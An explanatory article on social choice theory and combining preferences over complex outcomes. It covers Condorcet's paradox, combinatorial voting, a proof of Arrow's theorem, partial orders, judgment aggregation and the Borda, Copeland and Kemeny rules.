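# Social Choice Theory and the Combination of Preferences over Complex Outcomes in AI

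## What makes it hard to combine preferences over outcomes with many parts?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision or ranking. The standard example is an election, but the same mathematics applies to a board hiring staff or friends ordering dinner together. Economists and mathematicians developed most of the classical theory assuming that the options could be written in a short list. But options often have several parts, as with a menu, a set of referendum answers or a committee, and the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what a voter could read, let alone rank. Researchers in artificial intelligence had run into the same problem when they tried to describe the preferences of a single user or program, and since the early 2000s people from both fields have worked together on the problem of combining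 such preferences across a group.

Majorities can contradict each other even when there are only three options. When options have many parts, there are also too many options to list, and deciding each part separately is risky because the parts depend on each other.

### Rankings, rules and majorities

An alternative, or outcome, is one complete option that the group could choose. Each voter has a ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst, which in the simplest version has no ties. The rankings of all the voters together form a profile. A voting rule turns a profile into a winning alternative, or several if they tie. The plurality rule, for instance, picks the alternative that the most voters rank first, without using the rest of the rankings. A social welfare function turns a profile into a ranking for the whole group.

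That can be a lot to ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, described a troubling election in 1788. A simplified version appears in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, the opening chapter of a handbook that Felix Brandt and colleagues edited in 2016. Eleven voters choose between Peter, Paul and James:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
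| 4 | Peter | Paul | James |
| 3 | Paul | James | Peter |
| 2 | Paul | Peter | James |
| 2 | James | Peter | Paul |

Paul has five first places and wins under plurality. But six of the eleven voters rank Peter above Paul, and six rank Peter above James. A majority comparison counts how many voters prefer each of two alternatives, and a Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in these comparisons. Peter is a Condorcet winner, so giving Paul the job would be hard to explain to the six voters who prefer Peter to Paul.

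So why not always elect the Condorcet winner? Because there may not be one. Three voters are enough to show it:

- Voter 1 ranks a over b over c.
- Voter 2 ranks b over c over a.
- Voter 3 ranks c over a over b.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c. We would expect a single person with those two preferences to prefer a to c, but voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Every alternative loses one head-to-head vote by two to one. Majority comparison is therefore not a social welfare function, because the resulting group preference can be cyclic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits this discovery to Condorcet (1785) and describes the group as having no best alternative even though each voter has one.

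Because of this cycle, the chair of a meeting can pick the result by choosing the order of the votes, even though the voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose the chair puts two alternatives to a vote and then pits the winner against the remaining one. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. If b meets c first, b wins and then loses to a. If c meets a first, c wins and then loses to b. Methods other than majority comparison have problems too. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every social welfare function for three or more alternatives fails at least one of a few requirements that seem modest.

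### When one part depends on another

The friends now order dinner, and they have to agree on one main course (fish or meat) and one wine (white or red) for the whole table. Each part of the outcome that the group has to settle is called an issue. Both issues here are binary, meaning that each has two possible values. The set of all combinations of values is called a combinatorial domain. This one has four members, which the friends could in principle treat as four candidates in an ordinary election.

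One of the friends, Anna, prefers fish to meat whatever the wine, but she wants white wine with fish and red with meat. *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) uses this pattern as an example of dependence between issues. Her ranking is fish with white, then fish with red, then meat with red, then meat with white. She can choose a main course right away, but she can't choose a wine until she knows what everyone is eating. If she votes for white because she expects fish, and meat then wins the vote, she has helped bring about meat with white, the dinner she likes least.

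A preference is separable when the favoured value of each issue does not depend on how the other issues turn out. Anna's preference is not separable, because of the wine. In *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, Lang (2003) gives the example of a group choosing a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine, with six options for each, which makes 6^4, or 1,296, possible menus. If the four choices were independent, the group could hold four elections with six candidates each and use any standard voting rule. However, *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, a survey by Lang and Xia (2016), warns that separate votes can give poor results even when preferences are separable, though the problem is much worse when they are not.

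Committees raise the same problem as food. Members of an association may not mind who becomes president or who becomes treasurer, so long as the two are not close friends. Referendums can raise it too. On 3 November 2026, Californians voted on 14 statewide propositions. *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026) treated them as 14 separate questions, which they legally were, but three of them were closely related. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax on billionaires, while Propositions 41 and 42 would have restricted new state taxes. In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the state's Legislative Analyst warned that if 41 or 42 got more yes votes than 40, the courts could find a conflict and stop Proposition 40 from becoming law, even if a majority had voted for it.

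A voter who didn't object to 42 thus had a reason to oppose it to protect 40. Some campaign signs read "Yes on 40. No on 41 and 42". The ballot had no box for "no on 42 if 40 is going to pass, otherwise yes". Voters rejected 40, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), so anyone who voted against 42 only to protect 40 had no need to.

### How many outcomes there are

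If people voted on whole combinations, Anna could rank the four dinners and nobody would have to guess. But each additional binary issue doubles the number of outcomes, so p issues have 2^p. Ten issues give 1,024 outcomes, California's 14 propositions gave 16,384, and 30 issues give more than a billion.

The number of possible rankings grows even faster than the number of alternatives, since N alternatives have N! rankings (N × (N − 1) × (N − 2), and so on down to 1). Because k bits can distinguish at most 2^k cases, a ballot that can hold any ranking needs at least log2(N!) bits, which is close to N × (log2 N − 1.44) for large N. With p yes-or-no issues, there are 2^p alternatives, so the ballot needs roughly 2^p × (p − 1.44) bits, which grows exponentially with the number of issues.

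| Binary issues | Outcomes | Bits for a full ranking | Bits for one answer per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,770 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 19.5 million | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 30.7 billion | 30 |

A full ranking of the billion outcomes of 30 issues would fill nearly four gigabytes for each voter. A computer could store it, but no person could produce it, since just reading the outcomes at one per second, without sleep, would take 34 years. People would reach their limit well before 30 issues. Chevaleyre and colleagues think that voters would already refuse at ten, where the ranking would take a few hours and "lots of energy".

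Even if all the rankings were available, finding the winner would take a lot of computation. One way to look for a Condorcet winner is to go through the list of alternatives once, always keeping the winner of the latest head-to-head vote, and then check the one that remains against the alternatives it has not yet met. With 30 issues, this can take around two billion contests, each of which requires consulting every ballot. Lang (2004) observes in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* that all but the simplest voting procedures need a number of operations that grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates, and some need far more.

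Restricting which combinations are possible can still leave too many for a voter to consider one by one. A club that picks 10 committee members from 30 candidates has about 30 million possible committees, compared with a billion subsets without the size limit. Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, studied a case with even more structure, in which a company's managers have to assign applicants to internships and each manager has a favourite assignment. With ten applicants and ten positions, there are 3,628,800 ways to fill every position. To keep the ballots short, Boehmer and Dierking had each voter name only a favourite, and assumed that how much the voter likes any other assignment depends on its overlap with that favourite. In all three versions of this idea that they tried, deciding whether some assignment beats every other in head-to-head votes is NP-hard,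 which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

This result shows that short ballots make voting easier, but the outcome may still be intractable to compute. The difficulty of the computation also depends on its goal. For example, Boehmer and Dierking found that an efficient algorithm can always produce an assignment that is not Pareto-dominated, meaning that there is no other single assignment that every voter prefers.

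### Four tests for a method

Any practical method has to give something up. Lang and Xia propose four criteria for judging a method: how much the voters must communicate, how much computation it takes to find the outcome, how wide a range of preferences the method can handle, and how good the outcome is, for example whether the method can ever choose a Pareto-dominated alternative. They think communication may matter most because the voters bear that burden.

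Asking voters to rank every combination is fully general. The outcome is as good as the chosen voting rule allows, and cycles can still occur. But with more than a few issues, the method requires too much communication and usually too much computation.

Simultaneous voting, in which the group votes on all issues at once but on each one separately, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Voters give only one answer per issue, and the answers are easy to count by hand. Referendums normally work this way. The method suits voters with separable preferences, but it can produce very bad results for others. Lang and Xia give an example with three voters and three issues in which the winning combination is the one that all three voters rank last.

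One compromise is to ask each voter for a single favourite combination and elect the most popular. The ballot is as short as before, and Anna can at least vote for "fish with white" as a combination. But if ten people chose at random among 1,024 outcomes, there is about a 96 per cent chance that they would all choose different ones, producing a ten-way tie under plurality. Real voters do not choose at random, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but Chevaleyre and colleagues still expect "catastrophic results" from this approach when there are more than a handful of issues. The chair could instead draw up a shortlist of combinations, but the outcome would then depend a great deal on the chair, much as it did in the three-voter cycle.

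A more promising approach is to ask voters for the reasons behind their rankings. Anna's ranking of the four dinners follows from three short statements: she prefers fish to meat, white wine to red with fish, and red to white with meat. People often have reasons like these, which are much shorter than a full ranking. If voters could state them in a precise language, a computer could work out the rest. CP-nets (conditional preference networks) are one such language.

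### What the two fields brought to each other

For most of its history, social choice theory had little use for such a language. Its great strength was the axiomatic method, in which a theorist states exactly what a fair procedure should satisfy and proves which procedures, if any, satisfy it. Theorists paid little attention to how long a procedure would take to run. For example, John Kemeny defined a rule for combining rankings in 1959, and other theorists later justified it in several ways, but researchers did not establish exactly how hard it is to compute until 2005. Lang (2003) also noted that theorists had studied voting rules extensively "up to an important detail", namely that they assumed someone could list the candidates.

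Computer scientists began studying voting in the late 1980s, when John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that finding the winner is computationally difficult under some voting rules. AI researchers added compact languages for expressing preferences and methods for learning people's preferences from a few well-chosen questions. In a 2002 conference paper, Lang combined these languages with voting and called this "combinatorial vote". By then several groups were working on related problems, and in 2006 they met in Amsterdam for the first International Workshop on Computational Social Choice. The workshop's announcement was the first text to use "computational social choice" as the name of a research area.

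AI researchers also borrowed from social choice theory. Those who build systems of many interacting programs need standards for a good joint decision, and social choice theorists had spent half a century making such standards precise. Practical use has come slowly. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), who all work in the field, complain in *Computational Social Choice* that after 25 years, studies that build and test a procedure for a real group of users "remain the exception". They also think that many people run elections without noticing. One of their examples is training language models on human feedback. Developers typically fit a reward model, a function that scores the language model's responses, to the judgments of many people, and in doing so they apply an eighteenth-century voting rule.

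## What does Arrow's theorem prove, and when does it apply?

For a long time, people argued about voting rules one at a time. Someone would describe an election in which the usual rule gave a bad result and propose a different rule, and a critic would then find an election in which the new rule did badly. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered all possible rules at once. He wrote down a few conditions that any reasonable social welfare function should satisfy and proved that, with three or more alternatives, only dictatorships satisfy them.

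### The conditions

Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, state the theorem for a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks at least three alternatives without ties. The social welfare function must accept every possible profile. For each one it must return a collective ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two alternatives, one is above the other or they tie. Transitive means that if a is at least as high as b, and b is at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c. There are two more conditions:

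- Unanimity: if every voter ranks a above b, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each voter orders a and b. Where the voters put c makes no difference.

Any function that meets all of these requirements has a dictator, meaning one voter whose ranking the collective ranking matches in every profile, even when everyone else has the opposite ranking. Agreeing with the result of one election does not make someone a dictator.

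Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions allows a function with no dictator to satisfy the rest. With only two alternatives, ordinary majority voting does this, since a cycle needs at least three. With more alternatives, majority comparison still satisfies unanimity and independence, but it isn't transitive for profiles like the three-voter cycle. It would be transitive if such profiles never occurred, so the theorem must require the function to accept every profile. Without the unanimity condition, a function could always declare all alternatives tied. That function satisfies independence and has no dictator, but it ignores even a preference that every voter shares.

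Independence is harder to judge. Suppose a function ranks the candidates by their number of first places. In Condorcet's election with eleven voters, Paul had five first places, Peter four and James two. If the two voters who put James first move him to the bottom, Peter becomes their favourite and overtakes Paul with six first places. The collective order of Peter and Paul flips, although none of the eleven voters changed how they rank the two.

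### The proof

Brandt and colleagues prove the theorem by examining which groups of voters can determine the collective ranking of a pair. A group is decisive for a over b if the collective ranking puts a above b whenever every member does, whatever the other voters prefer. Unanimity means that the group of all voters is decisive for every pair. A dictator is a group of one that is decisive for every pair. The proof starts with the group of all voters and shrinks it.

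The first step shows that power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Suppose that a group G wins on a against b when everyone else is opposed: if all members of G rank a above b and all other voters rank b above a, the collective ranking has a above b. Take any third alternative c and consider these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | a, b, c |
| Each other voter | b, a, c or b, c, a |

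The collective ranking puts a above b by assumption and b above c by unanimity, so it puts a above c by transitivity. Independence means that the collective order of a and c can depend only on how the voters order a and c. The members of G all put a above c, and the other voters were free to order the two either way. So G is decisive for a over c, regardless of how the other voters rank the two or where anyone ranks b.

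A similar profile replaces the winner of the pair instead of the loser:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | c, a, b |
| Each other voter | c, b, a or b, c, a |

Here the collective ranking puts c above a by unanimity and a above b by assumption, so it puts c above b. The other voters could order c and b in any way, so G is decisive for c over b.

Repeating these two moves extends G's power to every pair of alternatives. For example, if G can impose a over b, then it can impose a over c, then b over c, and then b over a.

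The second step shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Split such a group into two parts, G1 and G2, each with at least one member, and consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G1 | a, b, c |
| Members of G2 | b, c, a |
| All other voters | c, a, b |

These are the three rankings of the Condorcet cycle, with groups in place of single voters. Everyone in G1 and G2 ranks b above c, and the two groups together are decisive, so the collective ranking puts b above c. Since the collective ranking is complete, it must also compare a with c, and there are two cases.

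If a is above c, then G1 has won against everyone else, because only its members rank a above c. By independence, G1 would win on this pair in every other profile with the same division of opinion. The first step showed that a group that can do this for one pair is decisive for all pairs, so G1 is decisive for all pairs.

If a is not above c, then c is at least as high as a. Since b is above c, b is also above a by transitivity. Only the members of G2 rank b above a, so by the same reasoning G2 is decisive for all pairs.

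One of the two parts is therefore decisive. If it has more than one member, we can split it again, and since the number of voters is finite, we eventually reach a single voter, who is the dictator. With infinitely many voters, the splitting might never get down to one person, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that the theorem then fails.

The profile in the second step explains why people often describe Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. D'Antoni formally proved that relationship, but only for rankings without ties. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) extends the proof to voters who are indifferent between some alternatives.

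### Two voters, three alternatives and a computer

In *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, Tang and Lin (2009) prove Arrow's theorem using a computer for the last part. They first show that if a function satisfying unanimity and independence without a dictator existed for some large election, one would also exist for a smaller election. To remove an alternative, they put it at the bottom of every ballot, apply the function and cross that alternative off the result. To remove a voter, they make one voter copy another's ballot. Both operations clearly preserve unanimity and independence. It is harder to show that one can always choose an alternative, or a pair of voters, so that the operation doesn't create a dictator.

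So it is enough to check two voters and three alternatives. Each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 36 profiles, and a function has to assign one of six results to each profile. That gives 6^36 functions, or about 10^28, far too many to try one by one. Tang and Lin's program filled in the results profile by profile and backtracked whenever a partial assignment broke unanimity or independence. In less than a second, it found exactly two functions that satisfy both conditions, one that always returns the first voter's ranking and one that always returns the second's.

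Tang and Lin also wrote the conditions as formulas in propositional logic, with 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. The solver established in less than a second that none exists. Other researchers, including Wiedijk in 2007 and Nipkow in 2009, have used computers to check existing proofs of Arrow's theorem line by line (*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*). Tang and Lin's reduction has been more useful for finding new results. Chatterjee and Sen (2014) reviewed the early work and found that both studies they examined used the same strategy of shrinking the problem and then computing.

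When Tang and Lin dropped unanimity, their program found that only 94 of the 10^28 functions satisfied independence. Two are dictatorships, two reverse one voter's ranking, and six always give the same result regardless of the votes. The remaining 84 can produce only two results, which differ in the order of a single pair. Tang and Lin concluded that the impossibility comes mostly from independence, and hardly at all from a conflict between independence and unanimity. The exact number depends on their decision to count only functions that never produce ties.

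### Ways out and what they cost

Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives can be placed on a single line so that every voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose that five friends with such preferences are deciding whether to spend 20, 30, 40 or 50 euros each on dinner, and their favourite amounts are 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The median, 30, beats 20 because the three friends with favourites of 30 or more prefer it, and it beats 40 and 50 because the three with favourites of 30 or less prefer it. If the friends remove 30 from the list, their preferences over the remaining amounts are still single-peaked, so the runner-up can be found in the same way, and then the rest of the ranking. Majority comparison therefore ranks the alternatives without cycles when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

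This result is due to the economist Duncan Black, and it doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it covers only some profiles. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no line makes the rankings in the Condorcet cycle single-peaked. Whichever of the three alternatives is in the middle of the line, some voter in the cycle ranks it last, which a single-peaked voter never does.

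Walsh's lecture slides *Preferences* (2007) give price as a practical example of single-peaked preferences. Such preferences are much less likely when outcomes have many parts. A single-peaked voter's least favourite alternative is always at one end of the line, so voters can have at most two different least favourites between them. If three of the friends have three different least favourite dinners, no ordering of the dinners makes all their preferences single-peaked. For preferences over California's 14 propositions to be single-peaked, every voter's least favourite combination would have to be one of the same two.

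Giving up independence looks more promising, because it causes so much of the trouble. Borda's points system and Kemeny's rule both do this. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a weaker version of independence that the Borda count satisfies. It allows a choice between a and b to depend both on which of the two each voter prefers and on how many alternatives each voter places between them. But that number depends on who wrote the list of alternatives. Suppose Anna wants white wine with fish and red with meat, and ranks two dinners between fish with white and meat with white. If the restaurant offers three red wines instead of one, and she likes them about equally, she ranks six dinners between them. Her ballot now counts for more in the choice between fish with white and meat with white, though her feelings about those two dinners haven't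 changed.

Another option is to collect more than rankings. Suppose two friends slightly prefer a seafood restaurant to a pizzeria, and a third is allergic to fish. An allergy looks the same as a mild preference for pizza in a ranking, so seafood wins by two to one. If the friends give scores out of 10 instead, the seafood restaurant might get 6, 6 and 0 and the pizzeria 5, 5 and 8, so the pizzeria wins by 18 points to 12. Sums of this kind always produce a complete and transitive ranking, respect unanimity, have no dictator, and order each pair by the scores for that pair alone.

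But someone has to make sure that one person's 8 means the same as another's. The economist John Harsanyi suggested in 1953 that we could compare people's well-being by using their extended preferences, which include preferences about who to be, such as whether it is better to be Anna eating fish or the allergic friend eating pizza. People disagree about this too, so their extended preferences also need to be combined. Greaves and Lederman (2016) show in *Aggregating extended preferences* that this runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend developing rules that violate independence. So making utilities comparable this way may still require giving up independence.

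Finally, a group could accept a collective preference with cycles or gaps. If it accepts cycles, it can use majority comparison unchanged, but the winner may depend on the order in which it votes on the pairs. If it accepts gaps, where some pairs have no collective order, the theorem changes more than one might expect.

### Preferences with gaps

Individuals' preferences can also have gaps, especially the preferences that AI researchers deal with. Walsh distinguishes three reasons why a program might have no strict order for two options. The user may be indifferent between them, the program may not yet know which one the user prefers, or the user may be unable to compare them. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2008) give the example of an apartment of 80 square metres for 100,000 euros and one of 50 square metres for 60,000. Someone who wants a large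 and cheap apartment may find the two incomparable, which is different from being indifferent. If the price of the large apartment fell by 1,000 euros, the buyer would prefer the new offer to the old one, but might still be unable to compare it with the small apartment.

A partial order is a transitive preference that can contain such gaps. Pini and colleagues asked what happens to Arrow's theorem when both the voters' preferences and the collective preference may be partial orders. The answer depends on what counts as a dictator. They define three kinds:

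- The collective order is always identical to a strong dictator's order, gaps included.
- Whenever a dictator prefers a to b, the collective order has a above b.
- Whenever a weak dictator prefers a to b, the collective order either has a above b or leaves the two incomparable.

A weak dictator has a veto but can't impose anything. There can be several weak dictators at once, but only one dictator.

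If the collective order can leave some pairs incomparable, a rule without a dictator exists. The Pareto rule puts a above b if every voter prefers a to b, and leaves the two incomparable otherwise. It satisfies unanimity and independence, and no voter can impose a preference, since one dissenter is enough to leave a pair incomparable. For the same reason, every voter is a weak dictator, meaning that the collective order never contradicts that voter's preferences. If two friends have opposite rankings of the four dinners, the Pareto rule leaves all four incomparable, so it doesn't help them choose.

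Groups usually need a more definite result. Suppose the collective order may have gaps but must have one clear level at the top or bottom. Pini and colleagues call this a restricted order, in which all the outcomes that nothing beats tie with each other, or all the outcomes that beat nothing tie with each other. They proved that with at least two voters and three outcomes, every unanimous and independent function that always produces a restricted order has a weak dictator, even if the voters' own preferences have many gaps. The Pareto rule does not always produce a restricted order, because when two voters have opposite rankings, the outcomes at the top do not tie, and neither do those at the bottom.

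Complete rankings are restricted orders, so the same theorem covers several combinations of complete and partial orders, including Arrow's original setting. A similar result holds for rules that choose only a set of winners rather than an order. When voters have partial orders without ties, any such rule that is unanimous and monotonic has a weak dictator. Monotonic roughly means that a winner stays a winner when no voter moves it down. For example, a rule that elects every voter's favourite has no dictator, but every voter is a weak dictator because their favourite is always among the winners.

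Pini and colleagues also found profiles on which majority comparison works. In their version, a beats b if the voters who prefer a outnumber those who prefer b and those who can't compare the two combined. One of their results builds on Amartya Sen's theorem about complete rankings, which says that majority comparison produces no cycles if every set of three alternatives includes one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition because nobody ranks the middle alternative last. Pini and colleagues proved that majority comparison also works for partial orders if every way of completing the voters' rankings satisfies Sen's condition.

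Another of their results applies when voters order so few pairs that the collective order can't contain a chain such as a over b over c. The first result is useful when voters' preferences have few gaps and are broadly similar, and the second when voters have compared very few outcomes. Many realistic preferences over complex outcomes have both long chains and many gaps, and neither result helps much with those.

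The form of the voters' preferences can also help by excluding troublesome profiles. For instance, if an odd number of voters rank binary issues in the same order of importance, and each gives more important issues absolute priority over less important ones, majority comparison can't cycle. Whether Arrow's theorem applies to a group thus depends on which profiles its members could actually have.

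### Linked yes-or-no questions

Some complex outcomes are sets of answers to questions, and some combinations of answers are inconsistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that this causes trouble in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses one of their cases, in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

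| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the doctrinal paradox, each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. Suppose the law requires both a contract and a breach for liability. Two of three judges find a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant is not liable if the judges vote on liability directly, but is liable if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results.

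Majority votes on the reasons for a decision can even conflict with a unanimous view of the decision itself. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee believes that two of these conditions hold, but each rejects a different one. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority.

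List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge a set of statements that includes at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". The group's judgments should be complete (they settle every statement), consistent, and deductively closed (they include every statement on the list that follows from the others). No procedure can guarantee this while also satisfying three conditions:

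- Universal domain: the procedure accepts every combination of individual judgments that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for all statements.

As with Arrow's theorem, there are ways around this result. One resembles single-peakedness. Suppose an odd number of people can line up so that, on every statement, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority judgments match that person's judgments and are consistent. The court could also give up systematicity by voting only on the contract and the breach, though List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which statements are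 the premises.

The group could instead require a larger majority. If there are k questions and the group accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it, the accepted answers can't contradict each other. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any given accepted answer, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's answers are consistent. With three questions, an answer needs the support of more than two thirds of the group, so the three judges would have to be unanimous. They aren't unanimous on any question, so they would accept no answers.

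All this is closely related to Arrow's theorem. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) treats a ranking as a set of answers to questions like "Is a better than b?" Suppose the voters in the three-voter cycle answer whether a is better than b, b is better than c, and a is better than c. The voter who ranks a over b over c answers yes, yes, yes; the voter who ranks b over c over a answers no, yes, no; and the voter who ranks c over a over b answers yes, no, no. These are the three judges' answers in a different order. The majority answers are again yes, yes, no, which violate transitivity.

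Dietrich and List proved a theorem about combining judgments and derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, as a special case. The conditions of the judgment theorem are universal domain, complete and consistent group judgments, unanimity, and independence, which is systematicity without the requirement to treat all statements the same way. If the logical links between the statements are close enough, only a dictatorship satisfies these conditions.

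The statements on the list must be linked in two ways. One kind of link is a chain of inferences, which must run from any statement that could be true or false to any other. At each step, the current statement implies the next with the help of other statements on the list, which must be compatible both with the current statement and with the denial of the next. Rankings have such chains. For example, "a is better than b" implies "a is better than c" if we also know that b is better than c. The first step of the proof by decisive groups uses this inference to extend a group's power from pair to pair, and eventually from "a over b" to "b over a".

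A contradictory set of statements is minimal if dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent. The list must also contain a minimal contradictory set of at least three statements, and a minimal contradictory set that becomes consistent if we replace an even number of its statements with their denials. For rankings, the set "a over b, b over c, c over a" meets both requirements.

A no to one of the court's questions never forces a yes to another, so no chain leads from a no to a yes. The court can therefore satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator by answering yes to a question if all the judges do, and no otherwise. Its answers are always consistent, because if all the judges find a contract and all find a breach, they all find the defendant liable. The procedure violates systematicity because a yes requires every judge, while a no requires only one.

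This is the Pareto rule again, with the same drawback that any judge can veto a yes. It works for partial orders for a similar reason. Denying that a is better than b means that b is better than a in a complete ranking without ties, but not in a partial order, where the two may be incomparable. Dietrich and List note that the statements describing a partial order need not have the chains that their theorem requires.

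## How can many rankings be combined into one?

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for combining rankings has some flaw, but a group that needs a ranking still has to pick a rule. Most rules in use give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Three of them, by Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, are especially common in AI research, and five voters are enough to make them disagree:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
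|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |

### Three ways to count

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system in 1781. With m alternatives, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. This is the same as giving an alternative one point every time a voter ranks it above another alternative. If N(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y, then

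Borda(x) = the sum of N(x, y) over all other alternatives y.

Three voters prefer a to b and three prefer a to c, so a gets 6 points. Two prefer b to a and all five prefer b to c, so b gets 7. The remaining 2 points go to c, so b wins, although a majority ranks a first. b has some merit, since nobody ranks it last and two voters rank a last. But b wins only because it gets five points for being ranked above c. If c dropped out, a would beat b by 3 points to 2.

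Arthur Copeland suggested in 1951 that we count contests instead of votes:

Copeland(x) = the number of alternatives that x beats − the number that beat x.

Here a beats both others and scores 2, while b scores 0 and c scores −2. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because no other alternative can win all its contests. But a three-to-two win counts as much as a five-to-nothing win. Ties are also common, as in the three-voter cycle, where all three alternatives score 0.

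Kemeny's rule compares whole rankings. The swap distance between two rankings, also known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Getting from a, b, c to b, c, a takes two swaps, first a with b and then a with c. The cost of a ranking is the sum of its swap distances to all the ballots, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the lowest cost:

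| Ranking | Disagreements with the three voters | Disagreements with the two voters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 3 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 5 |
| b, c, a | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| a, c, b | 3 × 1 | 2 × 3 | 9 |
| c, a, b | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| c, b, a | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 11 |

Kemeny's rule therefore returns a over b over c, with 4 disagreements, while the Borda ranking has 5. Kemeny's rule, like Copeland's, always puts a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed the Condorcet winner lower, moving it to the top would reduce the number of disagreements, since a majority prefers it to each alternative it passes.

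### Two arguments for Kemeny's rule

Counting swaps may look arbitrary. But Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's is the only rule for producing one or more rankings that treats all voters alike and meets three conditions:

- Neutrality: renaming the alternatives changes only the names in the result.
- Reinforcement: if two groups vote separately and their results have some rankings in common, then exactly those rankings are the result when the groups vote together.
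- A Condorcet winner comes first whenever there is one.

Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement, because the points from the two groups add up, but it fails the last condition. Copeland's rule satisfies that condition but fails reinforcement.

The theorem depends on applying reinforcement to rankings. No rule that chooses only winners can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet condition when there are three or more alternatives. Suppose six voters form a Condorcet cycle, with two voters each for the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the result is a three-way tie. In a second group, two voters rank bac and one ranks abc, so b wins. Since b is the only winner the groups share, reinforcement requires b to win when all nine vote together. But a then beats both b and c by five to four, so the Condorcet condition requires a to win. Kemeny's rule avoids the contradiction because the second group's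 ranking, bac, is not among the three tied rankings for the first group, so reinforcement does not apply. Brandt and colleagues point out that reinforcement is a good deal weaker when applied to rankings in this way.

The other argument comes from statistics. Suppose the five voters are friends who are guessing which of three restaurants is nearest, second nearest and farthest away. There is a correct ranking, but nobody knows it. Each friend compares every pair of restaurants and gets each comparison right with probability p, which is greater than 1/2. If the answers form a cycle, the friend starts again. Each mistake replaces a factor of p with a factor of 1 − p, so the probability of a ballot that is d swaps from the truth is proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^d. The friends guess independently, so we can multiply these probabilities, which adds up the exponents. The probability of the whole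 profile is therefore proportional to

((1 − p)/p)^(total swap distance from the true ranking).

Since (1 − p)/p is less than 1, the profile is most probable if the true ranking is the one with the smallest total distance. Kemeny's rule thus gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the true ranking. Statisticians call this way of generating noisy rankings the Mallows model. Young published the argument in 1988 as a reconstruction of what Condorcet was trying to do.

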